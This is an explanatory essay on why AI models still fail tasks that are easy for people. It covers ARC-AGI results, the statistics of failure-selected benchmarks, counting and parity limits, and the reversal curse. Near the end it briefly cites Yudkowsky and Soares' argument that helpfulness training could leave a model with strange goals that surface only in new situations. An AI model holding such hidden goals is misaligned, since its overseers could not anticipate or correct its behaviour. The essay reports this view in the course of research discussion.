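*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at the second version, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. That success rate is lower than the 71.5% for the car-wash question. A typical puzzle just about fits the definition of an easy task used here, but with an average success rate of 62%, many of the puzzles must have failure rates close to 50%.

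For the third version, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who saw each game once and had one attempt at it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each one. ARC Prize removed or revised games that were too hard. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded (42%), and only six games had a success rate above 50%. All ten players beat the easiest game, and two of 14 beat one of the hardest. Players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session.

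Beating a game means completing every level, so the 42% figure understates how well people did. In the game that two of 14 people beat, at least ten completed six or more of the nine levels. Still, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under ARC Prize's efficiency measure. If the hidden games are about as hard, Astra outscored the average tester even in the standard harness. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

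### Did the failures move from one version to the next?

The designers were looking for tasks that models couldn't do, so near-zero scores at each launch aren't evidence that failures were as common as before. But the scores do show that such tasks still existed in March 2026, and that a model could do well on one version without doing well on the next.

Some smaller models were still in that position in late 2026. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.6% on the third, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. A model that is good at finding the rule behind a few grids evidently isn't necessarily good at exploring a game, though the efficiency scoring may exaggerate the gap.

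Two other features of the series fit better with failures becoming rarer. First, models approached 90% sooner on each new version, taking about five years on the first, about 16 months on the second, and about six months on the third if the more generous harness counts. Second, the tasks became harder for people. The average human score was about 64% on the first version and 62% on the second, but people beat the third version's games only 42% of the time and took longer over them. For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves, which most people would not find easy. If models had kept failing short puzzles that nearly everyone solves, the designers could have kept using those. This argument is only suggestive, because ARC Prize also chose games to test exploration.

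Higher scores can also come from practice with one type of task. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the third version had become public. ARC Prize credits the jump to 30.2% to better reasoning, but The Decoder also describes a check on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. If he is right, some of the progress on the third version would not carry over to other types of games.

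### Why a list of failures looks the same either way

If a model gets a fraction p of everyday questions wrong, a tester who picks questions at random needs an average of 1/p tries to find a failure. That is ten tries at an error rate of 10% and 200 at 0.5%.

The tester needs about 1,000 questions to collect 100 failures from the first model and about 20,000 to collect 100 from the second. A test that consists only of these failures makes the two models look equally bad, even though the second fails a twentieth as often as the first.

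Social media has the same problem on a larger scale. If people ask a model a million easy questions a day, an error rate of 0.5% produces 5,000 failures a day that someone could share. If the error rate then falls to a twentieth while the number of questions grows twentyfold, there are still 5,000 failures a day to share.

Many tests are weighted toward tasks that models have failed, though few consist entirely of them. Humanity's First Exam kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had missed, and entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize tested their tasks on GPT-3 before submitting them.

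A test built from one model's failures can also make the next model look better than it is. Suppose an old model always misses the same 50 of 1,000 easy questions, and a new model always misses a different 50. The two are equally reliable, but on a test made of the old model's 50 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 100%. Even a large improvement on an old test therefore doesn't rule out that the failures have moved to other questions.

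### Why scores can rise without any improvement

Even the same model will usually do better on a second run of such a test. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If people select cases partly because of bad luck, the luck will on average be better the next time.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester asks each one four times and keeps those with at least one wrong answer. The chance of at least one error in four tries is

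1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34

so the tester keeps about 344 questions. All of the roughly 400 wrong answers are among the 4 × 344 = 1,376 answers to those questions, so the model's accuracy on them in the selection round was

(1,376 − 400) / 1,376 ≈ 71%

When the tester asks the same 344 questions again, the model will average 90%, because it has not changed. Someone who compared the two rounds would see a gain of 19 points.

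The size of this effect depends on how consistently the model misses the same questions. If it always misses the same 100 and never misses the others, the tester keeps those 100, and the model scores zero both times. Most real models miss some questions consistently and others by chance. Testers can remove the effect of luck by using the first round only to select questions and publishing scores from new runs. A new model still has an advantage, because the testers didn't select the questions for its weaknesses.

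### Evidence that the type of failure changes

Selection explains why new failures are easy to collect, but it doesn't show that failures stay the same as models improve. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues found that weaker and stronger models failed the same tasks for different reasons. The models worked as customer-support agents for a fictional computer-parts shop and could search databases of customers, orders and products. People with customer-support experience wrote the 150 tasks.

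Weaker models often couldn't use the search tools properly. One task was to find customers at the gold or platinum loyalty level with urgent support tickets. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for a customer whose ID was "gold", and GPT-4o entered "high" as a ticket's status instead of its priority. Mid-level models could carry out a plan but not change it. The database listed the brand Vortex Labs as "VortexLabs", so a search for "Vortex Labs" found nothing. Several of these models then reported that the shop didn't stock the brand's graphics cards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried a different search.

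The strongest models more often missed what a message implied. When GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns", it left out one from a parent who wanted a refund for something a child had bought without permission. The parent mentioned that the package had arrived, so the item would have to go back. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Developers have since replaced all these models.

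Part of this shift could happen even if models got better at everything. A model that can't search the database never gets far enough to misread a customer's message, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose a weak model fails at the search on 60% of tasks and at common sense on half of the rest, while a stronger one fails at the search on 5% and at common sense on 40% of the rest. Common-sense failures then rise from

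0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of tasks

to

0.95 × 0.40 = 38%

although the stronger model has better common sense and fails far fewer tasks overall. In a case like this, fixing the early failures has uncovered later ones that were there all along. For a user, this still matters, because the errors that remain are harder to notice than a search that returns nothing.

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control a simulated robot in a kitchen. In one of the ten tasks, the robot must lift or tilt mugs to read the labels underneath. In another, it must weigh groups of parcels on a balance to find the odd one out. The instructions leave out the information the robot needs, and the model must decide when it has learned enough and press a button to finish. Five models made 500 attempts each, and the best succeeded in only 23%.

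To check whether clumsy movement was the cause, Liu and colleagues tested the three best models on each physical skill separately and gave them the information they would otherwise have had to discover. The models could carry out most of the required actions. Poor execution caused only a minority of the failures in the full tasks. The models often stopped exploring too early and decided before seeing the necessary evidence. They also rarely prevented or repaired the disturbances they caused while searching.

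Liu and colleagues conclude that better movement has shifted the difficulty towards deciding what to investigate. But their tests compare models from the same period, so they don't show where earlier models failed. The researchers also designed every task around hidden information, which makes failures of exploration more likely. Some of the tasks would be easier for a person than others. Most people would look under a mug without thinking about it, but weighing parcels to find the odd one out takes some planning.

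Astra explored the games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people, but in RoboQuest none of the five models, including Astra, succeeded in more than 23% of attempts. The games have fixed rules, and the model receives each screen as text. In RoboQuest's kitchen, it has to interpret camera images, and some mistakes can't be undone. Exploring well in the games was evidently not enough to succeed in the kitchen, but these differences make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from exploration itself.

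### Measurements that would separate the two explanations

The table shows what testers should expect from four kinds of measurement, if all the questions are easy for people.

| Measurement | If failures are disappearing | If failures are moving |
|---|---|---|
| The same test, repeated over time | Errors fall | Errors fall |
| Fresh variants of old questions | Errors fall | Errors fall |
| Questions sampled from real use | Errors fall | Errors stay about as common |
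| Tries needed to find a failure | Number rises | Number stays about the same |

Repeated tests are common, as with the second version of ARC-AGI. Fresh variants help to rule out memorised answers, as do the hidden puzzles that ARC Prize keeps for scoring. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that the winning system in the 2026 contest solved 91.25% of the second version's puzzles without internet access, and that four teams passed 85%. These systems couldn't have looked the answers up, but their makers built them for this contest, so the result doesn't show whether they would fail less often on other tasks.

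Only the last two measurements can distinguish between the explanations. A sample from real use would have to include conversations without filtering for errors. People would also have to mark which questions were easy, because users tend to give better models harder work, and the overall error rate could stay the same while errors on easy questions became rarer. The customer-support tasks are closer to real use than puzzles are, but their writers were trying to make them challenging.

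The cleaned tests of Vendrow and colleagues give a rough idea of how many questions it takes to find a failure, because the questions weren't chosen to defeat current models. GPT-4o's average error rate was about one in 42 questions, and o1's was about one in 133. This is evidence that failures on simple text questions became harder to find, at least over one step from a model without reasoning training to a model with it. However, the questions were public, and some may have been in the training data.

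New questions written each year without consulting any model would give a better measure. Testers who filter their questions already have most of the data needed, and could publish how many questions they wrote and how many they discarded because every model got them right. If the same kind of writers discarded 90 of every 100 questions in one year and 99 of every 100 two years later, failures would have become about ten times rarer, even if the finished tests looked equally hard.

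## Are the remaining failures built into the architecture or left by training?

The easy tasks that the best models still fail mostly involve pictures. These failures may come from the models' architecture or from their training. An architectural failure should persist despite greater scale, reasoning training, training aimed at the task, and tools such as a calculator, but disappear when developers replace the part of the architecture that causes it. A failure left by training should shrink with the right training, even if the architecture stays the same.

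### Letters hidden inside tokens

Tokenisation is the simplest candidate explanation, because a model that receives "strawberry" as two tokens doesn't receive its individual letters. If this were the main obstacle, models should do badly on tasks involving letters but well on similar tasks where each item is a separate token.

Reasoning models can largely avoid the problem with letters by spelling a word out before they count. But models also miscount things that tokens don't hide. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested more than 100 versions of models by asking how many letters were in a list such as "a, a, a, a", and lengthening the list until the model became unreliable. Every model failed on lists far shorter than the amount of text it can take in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted exactly up to a point, then gave round numbers such as 500 or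 1,000. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, made its first mistake at 27 letters.

A signal inside Gemma rose with the count and broke down at the length where the answers went wrong. Dai and Fan conclude that models count by passing through a limited series of internal states, much as people count on their fingers. Versions with long reasoning often used several times as many tokens but counted little further, and some did worse. One possible reason is that a model copying out a row of identical letters can lose its place, whereas the varied letters of "strawberry" help it keep track.

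A person with a pencil could easily count 27 letters, but counting several hundred would be tedious, and many people would lose count too. The results are therefore evidence of failure on easy tasks only for the models that fail at low counts.

### A fixed number of steps

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A model that answers immediately therefore uses the same number of layers in sequence for a long question as for a short one.

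Parity is the usual example of why this might matter. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A person can read from left to right, starting with "even" and switching at every 1. For 11000, the running answer is odd, even, even, even, even. A string of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 such steps, far more than the number of layers in a model.

Faster methods exist because a network can do many things at the same time. Computer scientists describe one kind of fast parallel computation with a class of circuits called TC0. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines TC0 circuits as made of AND, OR and NOT gates and majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³. The circuit's depth, which is the number of gates in a row, has a fixed limit however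 long the input is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

This bound doesn't rule out parity. Majority gates with some extra constant inputs can check, for every number k at the same time, whether a string has at least k ones. The number of ones is odd if, for some odd k,

(at least k ones) AND NOT (at least k + 1 ones)

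so a circuit needs only a few layers of gates, however long the string is.

Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer with "hard" attention, which picks out particular tokens instead of weighing all of them, cannot compute parity. Extending the result to ordinary attention takes further assumptions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes transformers as "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", which goes further than Hahn's proof.

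The TC0 bound matters more for problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. If standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory are right, a transformer can't solve this for networks of every size without writing intermediate steps.

A chain of thought removes the bound because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. For parity, it can write down the running answer after every symbol. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a result from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023): a transformer that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied the car wash) showed that chain of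 thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers as they grew.

Experiments support the theory that written steps matter. In a 2021 experiment cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the GSM8K school math problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when researchers trained it to give only the answer.

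*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested chains of simple deductions, such as concluding from a = b and b = c that a = c. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 had what the paper calls a "One-Hop Limit". DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, kept its error rate below 1%, though it made more errors on longer chains. Training also mattered for models that didn't reason at length. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong at most about 22% of the time, much less often than DeepSeek-V3.2.

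The theorems about chain of thought describe a transformer that carries out every step correctly, which real models don't. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the effect in five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that imitate R1's reasoning. On tasks such as parity and adding a list of numbers, accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the length n of the input. If we ignore lucky guesses, it was about

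accuracy = e^(−n/ν)

where ν is the length at which accuracy has dropped to about 37%. For addition, ν was 26 numbers in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. This is what we would see if the smallest model made a mistake on about one number in 26 and the largest on about one in 364.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so a model needed more than twice as many parameters to handle lists twice as long. Failures on long inputs decrease slowly with scale. People would also find it hard to add 364 numbers without a mistake.

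### Errors on five symbols

The TC0 bound concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it can't explain a parity error on a five-bit string. There are only 32 such strings, and even a small network can store the correct answer for each.

Leading models have nevertheless made such errors. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looked for the smallest problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got wrong when it had to answer without writing any steps. He tried every problem in order of size and removed the randomness from the model's choice of tokens.

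| Task | Largest size with no errors | An error at the next size | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | 4 symbols | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Check whether brackets match | 10 brackets | A string of 11 | No | Yes |
| Find the fewest colours for a network | 4 points | A network of 5 points | 2 | 3 |

This measure is very strict, since a single error anywhere sets the limit. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 (126 × 126) of the smaller multiplications right without writing any steps, which hardly anyone could do. The errors on parity and brackets are more surprising. The brackets in a string of 11 can't all match, for example, because 11 is odd.

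Reasoning didn't always help. In January 2026, Sato gave the brackets to GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version with long reasoning, and it often still answered that they matched. He doesn't report how often, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2.

Tokenisation may contribute to the remaining failures. If the tokeniser packs several digits or brackets into one token, the model doesn't receive the string as separate symbols. Testing the same strings with a space between the symbols would help check this.

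Training is another plausible cause, because parity is unusually hard to learn from examples that give only the string and the answer. In the version that theorists study, the model must also discover which symbols matter. If it tracks all but one of them, it still does no better than guessing, so its score doesn't show that it is close. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites proofs that the usual way of training neural networks, by small adjustments that reduce the error, can't solve this version from strings and answers alone. But *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a transformer can learn it efficiently when training breaks it into steps.

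GPT-5.2 had an easier task, because the question makes clear that every symbol matters. The proofs therefore don't directly explain its error, but they show that a transformer may be able to represent a solution that ordinary training would almost never find.

Training models on parity works well. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model reached 98.3% on parity with a chain of thought after reinforcement learning on this and other tasks. Models can still struggle when parity is part of another problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) treats sets of logical formulas that contradict each other only because of a hidden parity mismatch as a core weakness of current models, though few people would find those easy.

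Scale helps with multiplication. Sato tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, again without written steps. The smallest answered 2 for 1 × 1. The model with 7 billion parameters got everything right up to 22 × 22, and the one with 72 billion up to 42 × 42. In the largest model, 90% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, as often happens when a person forgets to carry a digit. Its accuracy also depended much less on how often a multiplication appeared in web text. Larger models therefore seem to rely more on calculation and less on memory. A calculator would remove most of the remaining errors, but Sato points out that a model may not use one for small numbers.

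### Facts that models recall in only one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models often can't do this. The researchers invented celebrities, such as the composer Uriah Hawthorne, and trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about them. The largest GPT-3 model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences gave the description first, but never when they gave the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

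Smaller models failed in the same way. Rewording the facts didn't help, nor did training on other facts in both orders. But models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they didn't lack the logical ability to do it.

The likely cause is next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to predict B after A:

p(B | A) goes up, but p(A | B) need not change

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private people.

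Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They got much better results by also training the model on reversed text, with names kept intact.

Two experiments from 2026 help separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the architecture and training method the same but added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the data. A model with 1 billion parameters went from almost 0% to 50% on reversed facts. Another form of the added sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes close to stating the reverse fact, although it doesn't name the husband. Still, a small change in the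 data made the same architecture generalise much better.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid some words in each sentence and trained models to restore them, so the models sometimes had to work out A from B. Gemma 3 4B then recalled 45% of the reversed facts about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once, recalled 86%.

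When the training never hid A, both scores fell to zero. BERT's result is the most informative because reading in both directions is an architectural change, and it didn't help unless training also made the model predict A. Coda-Forno and colleagues add that even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. Training can therefore fix the behaviour without teaching the general rule that one fact implies the other.

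Recent models still have a milder form of the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding text, so they had learned nearly all of the facts. But models answered fewer reverse questions correctly than direct ones. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

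The difference disappeared when the models chose from a list of answers. This may be because a list lets the model check each name in the direction it learned, for example by checking whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Reasoning may help in a similar way, since a model can think of several bands and check each one. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had learned but couldn't recall directly, with the largest gains on little-known facts and reverse questions. Most people would not know many of these facts in either direction, so the scores are better evidence about how models recall facts than about how often they fail easy questions.

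### What training rewards

Karpathy attributes models' uneven ability to how they are trained. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he argues that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Models have therefore improved enormously at programming and mathematics, but less at writing or giving advice, which have no clear score to train on. He contrasts OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles silly questions, with a paid coding model that can work alone for an hour. These are different systems, so part of the contrast comes from which one people use.

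This explanation fits the car-wash question, where the difficulty is noticing what the user left out. It doesn't fit parity or matching brackets, since a one-line program can check the answers. It also doesn't fit counting objects in computer-generated pictures, since the program that draws the picture can output the correct count. Failures on these tasks depend on whether developers train on them, and developers have more reason to reward a model for fixing software than for counting brackets.

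Ding and colleagues' small model solved far more picture puzzles after further training, even though they left its vision encoder unchanged. The model had therefore not reached the limit of its architecture before that training.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

A small experiment shows how training alone can produce this kind of unevenness. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, solved each with an ordinary program, and wrote each solution as a sequence of tokens, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop when the board was solved. The model learned to predict the next token.

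It then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised them, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But it failed on a board that was one move from the solution and on one that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. In a million training boards, we would expect

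1,000,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.33

so the model had probably never started from one.

Every training solution passed through a board one move from being solved, and the model made the right last move when it reached such a board after dozens of other moves. But it had no practice with sequences that started from such a board, and its skill at finishing long solutions didn't carry over to them.

Large language models learn from far more varied text than Bhatia's model did, and his model had no reinforcement learning, so his result doesn't show why a leading model miscounts mugs. But some easy facts may be rare in ordinary text for a similar reason. People seldom write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, because readers already know it.

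Critics see such results as evidence against the architecture. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* says that training could remove each of the simple failures it lists. But it argues that if everything else the models have learned doesn't carry over to tasks this simple, this kind of architecture may not be capable of new reasoning at all.

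The strongest reason not to dismiss a failure just because training can fix it is that developers can't write practice questions for every situation in advance. But poor generalisation can come from the training data as well as the architecture. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, adding uninformative sentences to the data let the same network answer half of the reversed questions. A better test of the critics' view would be to check whether models trained on a wide range of simple tasks also improve on simple tasks they have never practised.

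### Which explanations pass the test?

The table applies the test to the main candidates. A dash means that none of these studies tested the change.

| Failure | More scale | Reasoning training | Targeted training | Tools | Changed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters hidden in tokens | – | Mostly fixes it | – | A program can count them | – |
| Long chains of deductions | – | Errors below 1% in R1 | – | – | More steps should help, in theory |
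| Long rows of identical letters | Newer models often count further | Little or no gain | – | – | – |
| Facts in reverse | No gain in GPT-3 | Recovers some | Large gains | – | Reading both ways isn't enough |
| Misread pictures | Slow gains | Mixed | Large but partial gains | Large but partial gains | – |

None of these failures passes the whole test. The limit on sequential steps has the best theoretical support, but it applies to models that answer immediately, and a chain of thought removes it. The reversal curse depends mainly on what models are trained to predict, although it looked architectural in 2023, when neither larger models nor more varied wording helped.

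The failure to count rows of identical letters is a better candidate for an architectural limit, because longer reasoning barely helps. However, nobody in these studies trained a model specifically for this task or changed the architecture. One could test a looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looping can add sequential steps much as a chain of thought does. If a looped model counted much further than an ordinary one with the same training, the fixed number of layers would be a likely cause of the failure.

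A failure shared by several companies' models isn't enough to show an architectural limit. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 Snowflake logic puzzles in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time. The two tests used different settings, and the puzzles aren't easy for people, but the October results show that an architectural limit didn't cause the April failures.

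Misread pictures are the most important open case, since they make up most of the errors the best models still make on easy questions. Training and tools both help a lot, which suggests that the architecture isn't the only cause. But Ding and colleagues' model still failed most of its puzzles after training, and they didn't try a different vision encoder. To find out whether the encoder loses details the model needs, researchers would have to train two models on the same pictures and questions, with encoders that differ only in how much detail they keep.

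## Do the remaining failures show a mind unlike a human one?

Even if training eventually removes the failures that remain, some researchers think they already reveal something about how models work. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In people, abilities rise together.
2. A person who can prove theorems can therefore also count mugs.
3. Some models can help prove theorems but miscount mugs.
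4. So these models reach their answers in a different way from people.

Karpathy accepts the first step of this argument. The Indian Express quotes him calling people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities "highly correlated". Mitchell comes closest to making the whole argument. She writes that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, that this isn't true of AI, and that whatever internal models of the world LLMs may have "are not like ours". Her evidence includes LLMs' bizarre errors, inconsistency and poor generalisation. She also argues, independently of these failures, that people learn by acting in the world, with bodies and things they care about, while an LLM learns by predicting text.

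In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus concludes from a 2026 survey of failures that LLMs are the wrong approach and that companies should look for alternatives, which is a claim about engineering rather than about whether models think like people. The survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), explicitly doesn't try to settle whether models reason like people. It describes some errors that people typically avoid and others that copy human biases.

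In their 2025 book, quoted by Lawfare, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect "an alien mechanical mind", but their argument is about goals. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, they argue, training a model to be helpful could leave it with strange goals that appear only in new situations. A model could count mugs perfectly and still have such goals, so counting errors are hardly evidence for or against their view.

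### Abilities also rise together across models

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, where 1 means identical rankings.

In other studies, a single number for general ability can explain most of the difference between models. The share was 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), 79% for a set of leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and 90% for 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The last paper gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people.

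These figures measure whether those who do better on one test also do better on another. They don't measure how uneven each model is, so they don't show that models are less jagged than people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on theorems and 10, 20 and 30 on counting mugs, while three people score 1, 2 and 3 on theorems and 97, 98 and 99 on mugs. The two scores are perfectly correlated within each group, even though every model is much worse at counting than at theorems and every person is much better at it.

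A simple model of test scores shows why:

score of model m on test i = a_i + b_i × g_m + e_mi

Here a_i is the average score on the test, g_m is how far the model's general ability is above or below average, b_i is how much the test depends on general ability, and e_mi is the remainder. Calculating a correlation subtracts a_i, so the correlations depend only on the last two terms. The gap between theorems and mugs is mostly in a_i, so the correlations leave most of it out.

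The choice of models and tests also raises the correlations. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Similarly, testing five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together would show that arithmetic ability correlates with shoe size. Karpathy's observation that human abilities improve together from birth to adulthood describes the same kind of correlation across ages, and successive models have also improved at most things together.

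Most of the tests are also alike. The 90% figure comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, none of which involves counting objects in a picture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the differences between 156 models' scores on ten standard tests. The paper interprets this as a sign that many tests measure the same thing, and argues for testing models separately on basic cognitive tasks.

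Performance is somewhat uneven even within the standard tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, after accounting for general ability, the main remaining difference between models was a profile common in Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Because it is common in one company's models, it probably reflects that company's training choices more than anything LLMs have in common.

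The first step of the argument is therefore true of people too, so it doesn't distinguish them from models. People and models differ in which tasks are hard for them. We can safely guess that a person who can prove theorems can also count mugs, but the same guess about a model may be wrong.

### People slip on simple questions too

The second step is nearly true by definition, because people can't look very uneven on a test of tasks that most of them do correctly. A test of tasks that are easy for models, such as the multiplications GPT-5.2 does without written steps, would make people look strange instead.

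Even professional mathematicians fail some short problems. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D but are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which academic mathematicians were right less than half the time.

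The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) reports that people given new questions of this type got 38% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time.

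In the Moses illusion, which involves no arithmetic, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. They have the knowledge but don't use it. A model makes a similar error when it can state that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed but still recommends walking there.

So many people miss these questions that they aren't easy in the sense used here, and they don't show that a mathematician would miscount four mugs. But they show that people can make systematic mistakes on questions they have the knowledge to answer, so such mistakes alone aren't a sign of a different kind of mind.

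Comparisons with people also go wrong when they set the human standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens the validity of comparisons between people and neural networks. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, the best models did better than people on a single try.

### Human-like errors that appeared and then vanished

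Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same 150 new reflection questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The table shows the results for five of them, in per cent.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15 | Below 5 |
| GPT-3-curie | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 |
| People | 38 | 55 |

The smaller models mostly gave wrong answers that would not tempt a person, and their few correct answers seemed accidental. Larger models understood the questions well enough to be drawn to the tempting wrong answer, and they gave it more often than people did. In later models, this error almost disappeared. The pattern was similar on fifty questions in the style of the Moses illusion. GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for 72% of them, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

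Writing out the steps doesn't explain most of the improvement. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, its accuracy on the reflection questions fell from 95% to 88%. The questions had new numbers and settings but relied on existing tricks, so OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT-4 on similar puzzles.

GPT-3-davinci-003 made human-like errors more often than ChatGPT-4, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had a more human-like mind. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT-4 had learned to avoid a mistake that most people still make, which made its answers more accurate and less like people's.

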